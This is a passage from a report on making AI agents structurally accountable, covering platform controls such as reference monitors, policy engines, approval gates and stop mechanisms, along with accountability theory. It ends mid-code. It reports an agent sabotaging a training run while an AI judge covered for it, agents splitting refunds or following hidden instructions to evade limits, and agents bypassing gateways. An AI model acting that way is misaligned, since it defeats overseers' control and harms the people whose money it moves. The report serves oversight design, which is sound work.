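# Structural accountability for AI system behaviour: technical controls and human governance

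## Who and what shapes an AI system's behaviour in use

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions through software tools, such as sending a message or changing a record. Companies that build or use agents can restrain them with technical controls and organisational processes. Technical controls are mechanisms that permit, block, limit, delay or record an agent's actions. They are built into the platform, which is the software and infrastructure that connects the model to the world. Organisational processes, such as approval, review and incident response, are carried out by people with assigned duties. How the controls and processes fit together affects whether anyone is accountable for an agent, meaning that they must explain its conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences.

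Often one company, the developer, trains the model behind an agent, and another, the deployer, puts it to use. An insurer that processes claims with an agent running on another company's model is a deployer. Anthropic develops the Claude models and is also a deployer when its own engineers write code with them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes another party, the agent supplier, which sells agents as a service and sometimes sends its own engineers to fit them to the customer's systems. An organisation can therefore deploy an agent without having trained the model or written the platform, and the supplier then holds some of the information the organisation would need about the agent.

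### One action, from request to effect

Agents work in a loop. The model plans a step, the platform carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as input for the next step. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) illustrates this with receipts from a business trip. Claude transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and the vendor, picks a category and submits the claim through the company's system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, Claude may ask the user whether to fetch the expense policy from the shared drive before trying again.

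The model does not act on the expense system directly. Some of its output takes the form of a tool call, which names a tool and supplies the arguments. The platform in *Agentao* (2026) is based on this separation. The model may propose an action, but the surrounding software determines whether and how it is carried out.

Several checks can come between the action a model proposes and its effect. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026), which tests one commercial system for governing agents, gives the example of a customer who asks for a refund. The model proposes a call to the refund tool for 450 dollars. A small library wrapped around the tool holds the call and sends it to a separate service. That service reads counters, such as how often the agent has repeated the call, and looks the tool up in a register. A policy engine compares the call with written rules. The service also checks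 whether an operator has switched the agent off and whether any budget remains. It then logs its decision and, once the database has stored the entry, returns one of three answers: allow, deny, or ask a person. If the answer is "allow", the library runs the tool and the customer is refunded. Shaw measured a median of 32 milliseconds for the whole check on a single laptop with no faults in the system.

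Writing the log entry before giving the answer is a deliberate choice, and not every system makes it. If the refund went out first and the database then crashed, an auditor would find no record of who authorised the payment. The drawback of Shaw's order is that the log can contain an "allow" for a refund that never happened, because the answer reached the library too late. The log therefore records what was decided, but not whether it was carried out.

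The third answer, "ask a person", is for actions that are lawful but consequential. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an architecture in which the platform stores the person's decision alongside the agent's proposal. It also explains that the check should cover the action as well as the data, because an agent may be allowed to read an account but not to move the funds in it.

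### Four places that shape behaviour

Several things could have stopped that refund. Training could have made the model more likely to ask the customer a question first. The platform could have blocked the call. The company could have required a supervisor to approve any refund above 400 dollars, or a regulator could have imposed the same rule on every company in the industry.

| Place | Who controls it | How fast it acts | Who can see it |
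|---|---|---|---|
| The model's training | The developer | Before use; a change means further training | The developer; everyone else sees only the resulting behaviour |
| The platform | Whoever builds it, and the deployer or user who chooses its settings | Often within a fraction of a second, on each action | Whoever runs it and holds its logs |
| The organisation's processes | Managers and staff, mostly at the deployer | Minutes to weeks | Staff; outsiders only as far as the company discloses |
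| Outside bodies | Legislators, regulators, courts, auditors | Usually months or years | The public sees laws and most judgments; the bodies see what companies hand over or must produce |

Training and platform limits are easy to confuse because both can lead to the same refusal. Training changes what a model tends to do. Anthropic, for example, places Claude in ambiguous situations during training and reinforces pausing over making assumptions. The company reports that Claude checks in with users about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt only slightly more often. This is consistent with the training having worked, but the comparison doesn't include a model without that training.

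A technical limit restricts what an agent can do, whatever the model produces. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives the example of passwords and keys. If they never enter the sealed environment where the agent runs, nobody can extract them from it, whether the attempt starts with a careless user, an attacker or the model taking an odd route to its goal. Training does not guarantee that attacks will fail. On one benchmark of hidden hostile instructions, attacks on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time on a single attempt, and 5 to 6 per cent of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts.

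Limits are weak in that they apply regardless of purpose. A cap of 500 dollars lets through a 450-dollar refund to the wrong customer. Unless somebody has written a rule for that mistake, only the model or a person can catch it. The distinction between limits and a model's tendencies also blurs in practice, because some platforms use a second model to judge proposed actions, and that model has only tendencies too.

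Several parties usually share control of the platform. Anthropic builds its own products, but its users choose, action by action, whether Claude may always do something, must ask first, or may not do it at all. A user might let Claude read a calendar freely and still require approval before it sends an invitation. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report from the United Nations University, treats choices of this sort as governance decisions as much as operational ones. ("Harness" is Liu's word for the layer that turns a model's output into actions.)

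That layer also affects how capable the agent is. In an older experiment that Liu cites, GPT-3.5 scored 48.1 per cent on a set of coding tasks by itself and 95.1 per cent inside an iterative loop. Testing the model alone is therefore not a test of the agent. Liu also warns that institutions with few engineers may come to depend on hosted systems that they can hardly inspect or modify.

Organisational processes supply information that the platform cannot derive from a tool call, above all who wanted the agent to act and who may approve the action. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that answers customers' emails. A policy requires the person who started the task to approve each message, so once the agent has written a draft, the system opens an approval task and waits. The framework calls for records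 of the agent's objectives and permissions at the outset, then of its actions and every human approval or override. The paper proposes and illustrates the framework but reports no trial of it.

The platform can do much of this record-keeping. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a platform that intercepts an outgoing email, checks it against the company's data-handling policy, asks for approval if the settings require it, and signs and dates a record of the outcome. But such systems record who carried out an action more reliably than they record the chain of people and agents who delegated it. If a sales manager tells an assistant to have an agent write to every customer, the log may show only the agent.

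Outside bodies rarely intervene in an AI system's individual actions, but they influence what companies build and what they are accountable for. Shaw notes that, under the EU's AI Act, suppliers must build high-risk AI systems so that they can log events automatically for as long as they exist, so legislation can affect what a platform logs. Courts mostly act after harm has occurred, and they hold people and companies responsible because, as Reid and colleagues point out, dismissal and liability do not deter an agent. Reid and colleagues therefore want an identifiable party to answer for each agent's actions and for the limits on it. They add that a company's own control ends where its agents start dealing with other people's agents. Contracts or shared rules may cover such dealings, but on the open internet there may be no common authority.

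### Why the question became pressing

A person could watch agents when they took only a few steps at a time, but by late 2026 that was no longer the case. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a run in which 1,000 agents worked for 28.7 hours without a researcher steering them and produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Each agent had a sandbox with no internet access. A classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a monitor also reviewed each action. People had set the task and supplied some of the groundwork, including 47 smaller results from an earlier proof.

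Mathematics is a favourable case because software can verify the result. For the earlier proof, which Anthropic published in September, dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines in 11 days, and nobody had to read them all to know that the proof was correct. Most work has no such checker. Reid and colleagues give the example of law, where it takes a qualified practitioner to judge the result.

Ordinary software sits somewhere in between, and the strain on its reviewers is visible. *The Gaps Agent-Scale Engineering Just Exposed* (Lee, 2026) reports, using the company's figures, that Anthropic merged roughly 2,500 changes a day into its shared code in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September. The later rate is about one change every three seconds, day and night.

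Anthropic is an unusual workplace, but *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found the same pressure across 718 firms. The study compared companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Agents made coding more productive, but output did not rise to match. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of changes came back for revision.

If reviewers read every request, a queue can form, but they may instead stop reading. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approved roughly 93 per cent of its permission requests, and Anthropic concluded that people give less attention to each request as they see more of them. The approval rate alone does not prove this, since most of the requests may have deserved approval. But a person who quickly approves almost everything is a weak safeguard against the rare request that should be refused.

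Reid and colleagues expect oversight to reach its capacity if it depends on people escalating problems to other people, and they want it to rely more on limits that work at the agents' speed. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) makes the broader point that present institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough. The incidents of 2026, in which agents gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems, made that assumption harder to defend.

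The obvious response is to move more of the checking into the platform, which is how Anthropic supervised its 1,000 agents. This leaves open what people should still do if the platform can stop bad actions. It is also unclear how anyone outside the company could tell whether the platform works when the same company runs the agents, runs the platform and keeps its logs.

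## What structural accountability means

A company that checks its own agents may behave well without being accountable, because accountability depends on what other people can make the company do.

Many writers on AI now start from the definition in Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which describes accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a manager, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. Bovens, a scholar of public administration, wanted to find out whether the institutions of the European Union answered to anyone, but the definition also fits companies.

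### The parts of the relation

Suppose a company's AI customer-service agent has been sending refunds to the wrong people, and a consumer regulator wants to know why. The company must first tell the regulator what happened. A press release would not be enough, because the company decides what goes into it and addresses it to nobody in particular.

The other parts of the accountability relation can hardly start without information. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) describes how the Houston school district used a vendor's secret algorithm to rate its teachers and relied on the ratings in decisions about dismissals and pay. Neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the algorithm arrived at a rating. The teachers won in court about a decade after the district introduced it.

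The regulator must also be able to question the company. It might ask why the platform checked the size of each refund but not the recipient. Kun notes that work on AI accountability often skips this stage and goes straight from the company's answer to a verdict.

The regulator cannot pass judgement without a standard of acceptable conduct. Courts have statutes and precedents, which is why Bovens considers legal accountability the least ambiguous kind. A regulator dealing with a new type of agent may have far fewer established standards to apply.

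Finally, the company may face consequences. Bovens requires only that they be possible, because that possibility separates being held to account from volunteering information. Consequences can include fines, a veto, a resignation or damaging publicity, and another body may impose them. An audit office, for instance, can usually only expose waste, and leaves it to parliament to press the minister.

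Kun reduces the accountability relation to three elements: the forum can request information, discuss it with the actor and impose a sanction. Kun's fuller model includes judgement between discussion and sanction, so the two accounts are similar. Kun also adds a final step, updating the AI system, because accountability is meant to improve future conduct.

Scholars disagree more about sanctions. Kun holds that there is no accountability without them. Bovens prefers the wider word "consequences" because it includes ombudsmen, who often get results without formal power to punish. Kun also mentions the political scientist Staffan Lindberg's narrower view that a sanction is part of accountability only when it punishes a failure to answer properly. On that view, a fine for withholding the refund logs would count, but a fine for the refunds themselves would not. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023),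 in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, are more permissive and treat a regime without enforcement as a surrogate for accountability. Bovens's position seems the most useful for AI companies, because a company loses little by giving a bad answer if nothing can follow from it.

Kun sometimes treats the AI system itself as the actor, which is harder to defend. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) imagines an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could get the program to finish by loosening a tolerance, which would hide the fault that mattered. A scientist who knowingly did this would risk their career, but the agent has no career to lose. Engineers can retrain it or shut it down, but that is a repair rather than a sanction. Sanctions also face a practical difficulty, since an agent under sanction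 could copy itself and acquire new credentials (*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, 2025).

An agent can still help with the explaining. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) describes a hypothetical earthquake in which a supply robot arrives late because its map is missing an obstacle. The human operator asks why it did not request a new map, and learns from the robot that a rule allowed this only when the old one was at least a day out of date. The operator then shortens the limit to an hour. The robot gives the account, but a person has to judge the rule and change it. In what follows, the actor is therefore always a person or an organisation.

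### Accountability and its neighbours

Cranefield and Oren cite a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of accountability. Several other terms are also often used in its place, and five of them matter most for AI agents.

Responsibility can be simply a duty. *Accountability in Computer Systems* (Kroll, 2020) gives the example of a judge, who has a duty to instruct the jury but is accountable for the instructions only if a higher court or some other body can review them.

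Liability is a debt to whoever has suffered a loss. In 1996, a software fault destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket, causing direct losses of about 370 million dollars. Kroll observes that the European Space Agency was plainly liable for the cost, yet no individual or team answered for the failure, because programmers, designers, testers and managers had all missed chances to catch the fault.

A company is transparent if it publishes its safety tests, but readers may have no way to demand the tests it left out. Cranefield and Oren cite the political scientist Jonathan Fox, who distinguishes three levels. Access to existing information gives only opaque transparency. The power to demand answers adds soft accountability, and the power to sanction or compensate makes that accountability hard.

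Traceability means being able to reconstruct what happened, for instance which rule allowed a particular refund. Engineers often call this accountability. Cheng and colleagues, for example, describe accountability largely in terms of the records their framework keeps. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes traceability from accountability. Its framework specifies what evidence is needed to judge accountability, but leaves open who is accountable.

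Compliance means following the rules. An agent can stay within its spending cap and still refund the wrong customer, and the company would still owe an explanation. Kroll similarly notes that many organisations with certificates of good security practice have suffered data breaches.

### What "structural" adds

Bovens (2010), in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. In the first sense, calling an organisation accountable praises it for being open and conscientious. In the second, accountability is an arrangement through which a forum can hold an actor to account, whatever the actor's character. Structural accountability is accountability in the second sense. The arrangement should still work if a conscientious company changes its managers or runs short of money.

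Beyond that, the phrase has no settled definition. For example, the 2026 paper *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* treats accountability as partly a "structural mechanism". The agents it describes include some that track their own actions, flag those that seem unfair and report their own part in failures. But whether an agent flags an unfair action depends on the model's tendencies, and a structure should not have to rely on those. Three more definite uses are worth separating.

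In one sense, a limit is structural when the system's design guarantees it. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) presents a system in which every consequential action must pass an outside checkpoint before it changes anything. The agent and the checkpoint both sign a receipt, which others can later verify by replaying the decision against the stored rules. How far such guarantees extend is an engineering question, but even a complete guarantee would be a form of control. Control can work without anyone explaining anything, as a locked door does, and Bovens warns that not every form of control is accountability.

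The other two uses concern people and institutions: who judges the controls, and who has the authority to act on the judgement.

### Separating the judge from the judged

In *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, Sawaf (2026) argues from four premises that AI companies cannot govern themselves, however hard they try. Sawaf calls governance "reflexive" when the same party governs and is governed.

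1. Governing is an activity like refereeing, licensing or auditing, in which the judge's authority must come from somewhere other than the party under judgement. A football team cannot referee its own match.
2. A system that evaluates itself fails together with its evaluator. If the model drifts, so does its view of what counts as drift.
3. Skill is no remedy. However capable an internal check may be, nobody has independently verified its verdicts.
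4. Current AI governance depends on the companies' cooperation. They set their own danger thresholds, run the tests and decide whether to release, while regulators rely on what the companies report.

Sawaf concludes that the judging has to happen outside the company's authority, but with a live connection to the system. Sawaf proposes a separate layer between the AI system and its users that would inspect everything passing in either direction and apply rules set by public authorities.

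The first premise is sound for a company as a whole. Novelli and colleagues also hold that someone accountable only to themselves is not accountable at all. But Bovens allows a manager to be a forum, so an engineer can be properly accountable inside a company. Internal review therefore holds staff accountable, but it cannot show whether the company itself is accountable to anyone.

The second premise is strong where a model grades its own work and weaker elsewhere. For example, a spending cap stays the same when the model's behaviour drifts, even if the same company wrote both. An outside judge, meanwhile, can still fail in the same way as the model it reviews. DeBardeleben cites simulations by Anthropic in which an agent sabotaged a training run it objected to, and the AI judge reviewing the record declined to report it because it shared the objection. A judge in another organisation, running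 on a similar model, might have done the same. Moving the judge to another organisation addresses a conflict of interest, but shared blind spots call for a reviewer with different information or a different design.

DeBardeleben asks that the process proposing an action not be its only approver and auditor, which is a weaker requirement than Sawaf's. One company can partly meet this requirement on its own. Meeting it makes silent failure harder but doesn't rule it out, because one attacker or misleading document could still deceive several reviewers at once.

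Sawaf's third premise is the most persuasive, but it supports a narrower conclusion than Sawaf draws. Outsiders need to be able to verify that a control worked, but they do not always have to operate it. If a company's platform produces records that the company cannot convincingly fake, an outsider can check those records without running a control between the model and its users.

That leaves cooperation, for which Sawaf's main example is the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. No company paused. The episode shows that companies can ignore a request, but it provides little evidence about laws, and Sawaf accepts that regulators can impose sanctions and bans.

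DeBardeleben recounts an example of compulsion from June 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it briefly suspended both models for everyone. The government did not need Anthropic's agreement, but it relied on the company to carry out the order.

Sawaf's own precedents support the same conclusion. Courts, financial auditors, bank supervisors, the US drug regulator and professional licensing bodies are all independent of those they judge. Yet drug makers run most of the trials that the regulator examines, and companies open their books to their auditors. Their cooperation is still necessary, but it does not depend on goodwill, because they would lose a licence, a market or a clean audit report if they refused.

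The proposed layer would need cooperation as well. Someone has to route the traffic through it, and a company that controls the servers could build a way around it. Sawaf concedes that the layer would not reach models running on a user's own computer, and leaves open who would operate it. The design also falls short of Sawaf's own requirement that serious oversight reach the reasoning inside a model, because the layer as described has access only to inputs and outputs. Sawaf leaves the technical details to a later paper, and nobody has tested the idea.

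A modest version of the argument survives these objections. Whoever gains from releasing an agent should not make the final judgement on whether its controls work, and the company should not be able to avoid that judgement by declining to cooperate.

### Authority that someone can use

The remaining use of "structural" concerns who is given authority. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) sets this out for banks and other regulated financial firms. The business units that use the agents own them and answer for what happens to customers. A separate risk function sets policy and challenges the figures, internal audit tests the controls, and the board answers for the overall level of risk. Every collective outcome should be traceable to a named human role. The aim is for evidence, rather than trust, to settle whether a firm governed its agents.

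Organisation charts of this kind often use the RACI scheme, which stands for responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. Several people may be responsible for a task, but only one is accountable for it. Cranefield and Oren note that this person also has yes-or-no authority over the activity.

In practice the two do not always occur together. Governance professionals quoted in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) fear agents that keep setting themselves new tasks when no clear human owner can switch them off. Kroll describes the opposite failure, in which investigators blame an accident on "human error" although the human had little real control over the machine.

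Naming a responsible person may also become harder as agents grow more autonomous. In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) prove for a formal model that, beyond a certain level of autonomy, no scheme can assign all the responsibility for an outcome without giving some party more than it caused and could foresee. But a person can answer for a control, and for the decision to rely on it, even if they didn't cause everything the agents did.

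### A working definition

The three uses complement one another, but none of the works discussed here combines them into a single definition, so the one below is this report's own. An arrangement for governing AI agents is structurally accountable if its technical and institutional design obliges someone, even against the company's wishes, to explain the agents' conduct to a forum that can impose consequences.

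Five conditions make this possible to check:

1. **Every relevant action is covered.** An inspector can list the agent's tools and credentials and look for a route that avoids the control.
2. **The governed party cannot quietly switch the control off.** There may be good reasons to suspend a control in an emergency, but someone outside the team that wants it off must find out.
3. **There is reliable evidence.** Kroll asks for records that are faithful to what happened and intact since their creation, and wants both properties to be evident to the overseer and to anyone who relies on the overseer.
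4. **A named person answers.** This control owner must have the power to change the control or stop the system.
5. **A forum can impose consequences.** It must have the right to ask questions, enough expertise to understand the answers, and some penalty or remedy within reach, directly or through another body.

Deciding which actions are "relevant" takes judgement. DeBardeleben suggests considering the possible harm, how uncertain the action is, how easily someone can reverse it and how likely the institution is to notice a failure. An assistant that only summarises logs needs far less structural accountability than one that can change a running system.

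The "governed party" also depends on whose conduct is in question. If it is a support team's conduct, the team is the governed party, and the forum might be the company's head of risk. If the company makes a claim to the public, the company itself is the governed party, and a forum that it can dismiss or overrule would not be enough.

The definition is stricter than some existing ones. Kun's example of accountability done well is pymetrics, a company whose software screened job applicants. In 2020, outside researchers examined whether the company kept its promises about fairness, including one to test every model against a US guideline that treats a hiring rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as a warning sign. The company helped the researchers with its code and would have had 30 days to address any bad findings before publication. It passed, subject to the limits the researchers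 stated.

The researchers had meaningful access and published a substantive judgement, so the audit was a form of accountability. But it took place because the company agreed to it, and publication was the only sanction. A company that expected to fail could have declined. To meet the fifth condition, some forum would have needed the power to require the audit.

### Three test cases

A platform might block an agent from issuing any refund above 500 dollars but keep no log. If the block has no gaps and nobody can secretly remove it, this arrangement meets the first two conditions but fails the third.

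The cap protects only against large refunds and does not make the company accountable for its decisions. Somebody chose the figure, and a customer with a valid claim for 600 dollars may want to know why the company turned it down. The company could not say how many other claims it had refused, or show that the cap was in force on a given day last month. Inspecting the code or proving its properties mathematically might establish what the control does now, but not what the company did with it.

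The second case is a perfect record that nobody reads. Kroll holds that records do little for accountability if people ignore them or never act on them. Whether the arrangement fails depends on why nobody reads the record. If no regulator, court or board has the right to open it, the fifth condition is missing and the arrangement fails. If a regulator could demand the record and fine the company for what it finds, the accountability relation exists, because Bovens requires only the possibility of consequences. Staff who expect an inspection may behave differently even if it never comes.

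That expectation fades, though. If a regulator has the right to read the log but no one who can interpret it, the company will eventually notice. So an inspector should ask whether the forum is allowed to examine records, when it last examined one, and what happened as a result.

The third case is a named owner who has no power to stop a release. This person can explain the controls to the board and lose their job if something goes wrong. This arrangement satisfies a literal reading of Bovens's definition, which does not require that the actor could have acted otherwise. It still fails the fourth condition, because the person who made the release decision has not had to explain it.

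Sawaf recounts a newspaper report that OpenAI pressed ahead with plans to allow adult content despite warnings from its own safety staff. Sawaf offers the case as an illustration, and it rests on a single source, but it does show that an objection has little effect without the authority to act on it. A company can meet the condition without giving its safety staff the final say on every release. It could let an executive overrule the control owner, provided that the executive signs the decision and answers for it from then on.

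## How platform controls check an AI agent's actions

A control owner can answer only for checks that the platform actually carries out. For example, an online retailer's agent may pay refunds of up to $200 alone, a member of staff must approve anything above that up to $1,000, and the platform refuses larger amounts. To enforce this policy, the platform needs mechanisms that identify which agent sent a request, prevent that agent from moving money in other ways, apply the limits, send requests to staff when they need approval, and record what happened.

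### The reference monitor

Computer security has had a standard for such controls since 1972. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers, but worried that a legitimate user might write a program to get at secrets above their clearance. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed the reference monitor to prevent this. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that program's user may do.

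The list can be laid out as a grid called an access matrix. Each row is a user or program, each column is something it might use, and each cell lists the operations it may perform, such as reading or writing. In the retailer's grid, the refund agent's row would contain "read" under order history, "pay, within limits" under refunds, and nothing under payroll.

Anderson required three things of the mechanism that does the checking:

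1. It must always be invoked. If some programs can skip the check, they become part of the security apparatus themselves and have to meet the other two requirements.
2. It must be tamper-proof, because a monitor that someone can alter protects nothing.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson applied these requirements to the HIS 635 computer and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read a file or print, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with this memory check suspended, so the monitor was not always invoked. The operating system as a whole did not meet the requirements for a monitor either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely, and security teams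 had already broken into it several times.

Like the program that worried the Air Force, an AI agent acts for a legitimate user, but nobody can be sure what it will try to do.

Whether a control is always invoked depends largely on where it sits. Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026), in *guardscope*, describe the usual positions. A gateway, such as agentgateway or the one in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, sits between the agent's software and its tools and can read the full content of the calls that pass through it. Other controls run inside the agent's software or in the operating system. Each control can check only the actions that pass through it. If the refund agent can also run code, that code might open its own connection to the payment server and bypass the gateway. A control in the operating system can cover many more kinds of action, but it works with file names and network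 addresses, so it could hardly tell a refund from any other message to the same server. Toyoda and colleagues therefore recommend combining controls at different layers.

A tamper-proof control has to run where the agent cannot rewrite it, so it is not enough to put the rules in the model's instructions and rely on the model to apply them. Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) propose something close to this in *Think Before You Act*, where agents consult a layered set of rules before each consequential action. They argue that this produces more robust compliance than an external filter, but concede that the same question can get different rulings on different runs and that hostile text in the agent's input can sway the outcome. Such deliberation may well improve an agent's behaviour, but, like training, it influences what the agent tends to do without guaranteeing compliance.

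The size requirement is also a reason not to use a language model as the monitor, since nobody can test one completely. A page of rules and a small program to evaluate them come much closer to meeting that requirement.

Anderson was clear that the reference monitor assumes the system has correctly identified its users, the communication lines are secure and the hardware works. An agent platform needs other controls to meet those conditions, and others to limit the damage if a check fails.

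### The controls on an action's path

| Control | Input | Decision | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and credentials | A token or key that comes with the request | Which agent is acting, and for whom | When the platform issued the credential and each use of it |
| Least privilege | The agent's role and its list of tools and data | Whether the agent has access to this tool at all | The list, its past versions and any refused attempts |
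| Isolation | An attempt to open a file, start a program or use the network | Whether the attempt gets out of the sandbox | The sandbox's settings and any blocked connections |
| Policy engine | The tool, its arguments and facts about the case | Allow, deny or ask a person | The answer, the facts and the version of the rule |
| Spending and rate limits | The new request and a running total or count | Whether the request would exceed the limit | The history of the total |
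| Human approval gate | The proposed action and its context | Whether the action goes ahead, as a person chooses | The approver's name, the answer and the time |
| Stop mechanism | A command from a person or an automatic alarm | Whether the agent may do anything more | Who or what stopped it, when, and what was unfinished |
| Logging | Events from all the other controls | Only which events to keep | The record itself |

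The refund agent should have its own identity. If it uses an employee's login, the log will show the employee making every payment. Platforms often issue a token, a short piece of signed data that identifies the agent and expires after minutes or hours. The service that receives a request checks the signature and expiry time. The token can also identify the person the agent is working for, which records part of the chain of delegation that many logs lack. The platform should keep the key to the payment system where the agent can't access it, and attach it to a request only after the checks have passed.

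Least privilege means giving each component only the access its task requires. The refund agent needs to read orders and pay refunds, but not to edit customers' bank details. How each tool is designed matters as much as which tools the agent has. If a refund tool accepts any account number, the agent can use it to send money to a stranger. Designing the tool to accept only an order number and an amount, and always pay the card used for the purchase, prevents this. In a retail simulation in *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), an agent sent a refund to a card that was neither the original means of payment nor a gift card. None of the rules in force covered where a refund could go, but a narrower tool would have made such a rule unnecessary.

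Isolation confines the agent's programs to a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to files and networks. It helps enforce the refund limit mainly by preventing payments from bypassing the gateway. If the sandbox's only outgoing network connection leads to the gateway, requests from code that the agent writes must go through the gateway too. Without isolation, a policy engine may judge every request it receives correctly and still miss a payment over the limit because the payment was sent by another route.

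Spending and rate limits require the platform to keep running totals across requests. The retailer might cap the total one customer receives in a month, or the number of refunds the agent pays in an hour. The platform has to reserve the amount before the money leaves. Otherwise it could check two simultaneous requests against the same old total and approve both, even if together they exceed the limit.

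An approval gate holds an action while a person decides whether to allow it. Cheng and colleagues include a sample log from such a gate, with settings for what kind of response the agent needs, from whom, when and through which channel. One weakness is that a language model read the log to determine whether the point for approval ("after email is generated") had arrived, so the gate's timing depended on the model reading the log correctly. A fixed rule could have made that check. Approval should also be limited to a specific action. If a supervisor agrees to a $640 refund on one order, the platform should accept that approval once, for that order and amount. This limit does not ensure that the supervisor reads the request carefully.

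A stop mechanism should not depend on the agent's cooperation. The platform can cancel the agent's credentials, so that every later request fails even if the program keeps running, and then shut the program down. Stopping the agent does not undo what it has already done. A payment that has already reached the bank may still complete, and an order may be marked as refunded when the refund was never sent, so someone has to check the unfinished work.

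Unlike controls that block actions, logging only records them. A useful log entry contains the original request, the decision, and the facts and rule version behind it. A separate entry should record whether the payment went through. Outsiders would also need a reason to trust the log, which requires further mechanisms.

### Rules written as code

The policy engine needs the retailer's policy in a form it can evaluate. Engineers usually keep these rules in files separate from the application's code. A compliance officer can then read a rule without reading the whole program, and the company can test a change before releasing it and look up which version applied on a given day.

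Open Policy Agent is a general-purpose policy engine. An application sends it a request as structured data. The engine evaluates the data against rules written in a language called Rego and returns an answer, which the application must enforce. The rule's author chooses the form of the answer, so a rule can return "ask a person" as easily as "allow".

Cedar, a language from Amazon Web Services, is narrower. Its engine either allows or denies a request by a particular user or program to perform a particular action on a particular resource. It denies any request that no policy permits. *Cedar* (2024) explains that the language is narrow so that software can analyse a set of policies mathematically, for instance to show that a tidied-up version grants exactly the same permissions as the old one. Cedar also ran much faster than Rego in the developers' own comparison.

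Cedar comes closer than most systems to Anderson's demand for a mechanism that people can verify. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), the developers wrote a model of the language in Lean, a programming language whose proofs a computer can check, and proved properties of it. They then compared the model's results with the working software's on large numbers of generated test cases. The proofs and modelling exposed four bugs, and the testing exposed another 21. The proofs cover the language but not customers' policies, so if the retailer types $2,000 instead of $200, Cedar will enforce the $2,000 limit.

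AgentSpec (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is a rule language for agents. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In one example, a bank transfer triggers the rule, which checks whether the recipient is outside the user's family and, if so, asks the user for confirmation. A request to send $100 to "Bob" goes through if Bob is the user's son, but waits for confirmation if Bob is a new colleague. Other enforcements stop the agent, run a prepared action such as slowing a car, or have the model reconsider its plan, though this last one is not a hard limit because the new plan may also be bad.

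AgentSpec attaches to LangChain, a common framework for building agents, at three points: before an action, after its result, and when the agent finishes. Unlike Cedar, it allows an action if no rule applies. This default suits a company that wants to forbid a few known dangers, but it also allows dangerous actions the company did not foresee. AgentSpec runs in the same software as the agent, so it is tamper-proof only as long as the agent cannot modify that software.

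### The refund rule at work

In Rego, the retailer's policy takes a few lines:

```
package refunds

default decision := "deny"

decision := "allow" if { input.amount > 0; input.amount <= 200 }
decision := "ask" if { input.amount > 200; input.amount <= 1000 }
```

The default applies when neither of the other lines does. It covers amounts above $1,000, negative amounts, and requests with no amount.

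Suppose a customer's headphones arrive broken and the agent proposes a refund of $150. The gateway checks the agent's token, confirms that refunds are on its list of tools, and sends the engine the order number and the amount. Since $150 is between $0 and $200, the engine returns "allow". The platform logs the decision, attaches the payment key, makes the payment and then logs the bank's confirmation, without anyone at the retailer having to do anything.

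The next request is for $640, for a faulty washing machine. The token and the tool pass as before, but the engine returns "ask". The platform holds the call and sends a supervisor the order, the amount and the customer's complaint. If the supervisor approves, the platform checks that nobody has refunded the order in the meantime and that the amount is still $640, then pays. The log also contains the supervisor's name and the time. If the supervisor declines, or doesn't answer before a deadline, the platform cancels the call and the agent has to tell the customer that the refund did not go through.

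For a refund of $2,500, the engine returns "deny". The platform makes no payment and shows no approval button, because the policy doesn't allow the supervisor to approve this amount. It logs the refusal and sends the agent a reason, such as "above the $1,000 limit", so that the agent can refer the customer to a department that handles large claims.

The reason may also prompt the agent to work around the limit. It could divide $2,500 into thirteen refunds of $200 or less, and the rule above would allow each one. Similarly, in a banking simulation by Yu and colleagues, an agent came across a hidden instruction and sent $40,000 in four instalments of $10,000, although the user had only asked a question. The recipient appeared in the account's history, as the rules required, and no rule limited the total.

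The retailer can deal with splitting by applying the limits to a running total for each customer, say over 30 days:

```
total := input.amount + input.already_refunded

decision := "allow" if { input.amount > 0; total <= 200 }
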